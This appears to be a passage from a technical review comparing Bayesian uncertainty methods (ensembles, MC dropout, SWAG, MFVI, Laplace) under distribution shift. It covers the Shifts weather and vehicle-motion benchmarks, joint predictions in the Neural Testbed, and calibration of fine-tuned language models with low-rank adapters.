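Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of HMC on CIFAR-10. On corrupted images, single SWAG and MC dropout networks matched HMC more closely than a deep ensemble did. HMC itself did poorly on these images, so a closer match does not indicate robustness.

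These rankings may be no better a guide to small datasets than UCI rankings are to large ones. Zhan and colleagues point out that the large studies had thousands of training examples or more. In their own experiments on the concrete data, MFVI overtook dropout once there were 100 training rows.

### Regression under real shift

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns classifiers, although UCI is a regression benchmark. Seligmann and colleagues include one regression task, in which a network estimates the wealth of places in Africa from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. For regression, their signed error is

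(1/M) Σ_m (p_obs(ρ_m) − ρ_m)

where p_obs(ρ_m) is the fraction of outcomes inside the model's intervals at level ρ_m. If the 50% intervals contain 30% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 70%, the error is −0.20.

They scored the mean predictions by their correlation with the true values, using the worse of the urban and rural results. All methods had similar correlations, with large error bars, and the deep ensemble's was 0.52. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change the score. The methods differed more in calibration. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models, but the best-calibrated method was a variational one that puts distributions on a small set of factors multiplying the weights. MFVI was among the best-calibrated single methods, but an ensemble of MFVI networks was the worst-calibrated ensemble.

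*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides a much larger test that, like UCI's, uses tabular data. The task is to predict air temperature, using ten million weather records that each contain 123 measurements and forecasts. The training records run from September to early April and come from tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test records run from mid-May to early July and come from snowy and polar climates.

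An ensemble of ten models had an RMSE of 1.52 degrees on familiar records and 2.37 on shifted ones. If its errors were Gaussian, prediction intervals kept at the width that covers 90% of familiar outcomes would contain only about 71% of the shifted ones. The models were gradient-boosted trees, so the main results don't rank approximations for neural networks.

Malinin and colleagues score uncertainty with a retention curve. They replace predictions, starting with the most uncertain, with the true outcomes and track the remaining error. If four predictions have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 3. Replacing the worst first lowers it to 0.75, while replacing any of the others first lowers it only to 2.75. The area under the curve was 1.34 for the ensemble and 2.32 for a single model, a larger gap than the difference in accuracy alone would suggest. Like the retinopathy studies, this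 method assumes that whoever takes over from the model is always right.

The weather data also show that recognising unfamiliar inputs and recognising bad predictions are different tasks. The epistemic variance distinguished shifted records from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the total variance. But the total variance was slightly better at identifying predictions with large errors, which the deferral rule depends on. This is because some familiar records are noisy and some unfamiliar ones are easy to predict.

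A second regression task in Shifts does use neural networks, to predict where vehicles near a self-driving car will go over the next five seconds. Malinin and colleagues trained on data from Moscow in dry weather and tested on data from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor that could include rain and snow. For an ensemble of five networks, the average distance between predicted and actual positions rose by about a quarter. Yet the ensemble's uncertainty separated the new conditions from Moscow with an AUROC of only 0.52, barely better than guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that other drivers' movements are so uncertain everywhere that the extra uncertainty from a new city is hard to detect.

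*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) applies three more measures to the weather task. One is the ratio of the RMSE to the square root of the average predicted variance, which is close to 1 if the predicted spread matches the errors on average. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) extends the collection with brain scans and another regression problem, predicting the power consumption of cargo ships.

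### Predictions about several inputs at once

All these studies score each input's prediction separately. That is enough for a single referral decision, but not for a series of decisions in which earlier outcomes inform later ones.

In the two-weight example, the large house with few rooms has an epistemic variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1. If a builder is considering 100 such houses, the unknown effect of size and rooms is the same for all of them, so if the first sells for less than predicted, the others probably will too. The average error over the 100 houses has a variance of 2 + 1/100, or 2.01. If the whole variance of 3 were noise, independent from house to house, the variance of the average error would be 3/100, or 0.03.

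The builder's best plan also differs. In the first case, selling one house reduces the epistemic variance for the rest from 2 to 0.67, so the builder may do better to build one and wait. In the second, the sale would give no information about the others. But the predictive distribution for any single house is the same in both cases, so RMSE, log-likelihood and coverage computed one house at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

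A joint prediction can. For k inputs it is

p(y₁, …, y_k|x₁, …, x_k, D) = ∫ Π_i p(y_i|x_i, w) p(w|D) dw

with the same weights w for every input. If two such houses both sell for 3 more than predicted, a model that treats their errors as sharing the epistemic part gives the pair a log density of −4.44, and one that treats them as independent gives −5.94. For MC dropout, getting the joint prediction right means dropping the same units for every input in the group, since a fresh draw for each input would destroy the correlation.

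Osband, Wen and colleagues built *The Neural Testbed* (2021) to score joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. It generates artificial classification data from random neural networks, so the true distribution is known. Some popular methods that predicted well for single inputs did badly on joint predictions, and the quality of joint predictions was the better guide to performance in sequential decision problems. UCI tables don't measure joint predictions, but the testbed's data are synthetic and don't reproduce a shift found in practice.

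### Language models

Language models raise a new difficulty because users rarely train them from scratch and instead fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large amount of text. Seligmann and colleagues tested this with DistilBERT, a small model by current standards, on two tasks. One was to recognise toxic comments, scored by accuracy on the demographic group where the model did worst. The other was to predict star ratings from the text of product reviews by people who were not in the training data.

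Ensembles were the most reliable choice on images, but here they were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Last-layer MFVI was among the most accurate methods on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than an ordinary network, and on the reviews it was clearly more overconfident. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks, which made it underconfident on the reviews.

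Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all members start from the same pre-trained weights and end up in the same mode. This can't be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles also shared starting weights, except in the last layers, and still helped. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

For larger models, users often train low-rank adapters instead of all the weights. Training keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it a product BA of two narrow matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. An approximate posterior over the adapter therefore takes much less memory and computation than one over the whole network. A full covariance for this one adapter would still need over two billion numbers, so Laplace approximations have to simplify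 it.

Keeping W fixed reduces the computation needed for inference, but every sample from the posterior and every member of an ensemble of adapters then has the same W. If the original model learned something false about a topic and the fine-tuning data don't cover that topic, all the samples may repeat the error with little disagreement. Some recent methods restrict the distribution further. The method in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace Inference* (Samplawski and colleagues, 2025) needs only about a thousand extra parameters to represent it.

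The shifts in such tests have been fairly mild. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2023) fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapters of a model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on elementary science questions and tested it on other science exams and on subjects such as law and health, where it was better calibrated than with ordinary fine-tuning. The topics changed, but every question was still multiple choice, so the model only had to spread its probability over a few listed answers. Free-form answers can be correct in many different wordings, and there are no listed options whose probabilities can be calibrated.
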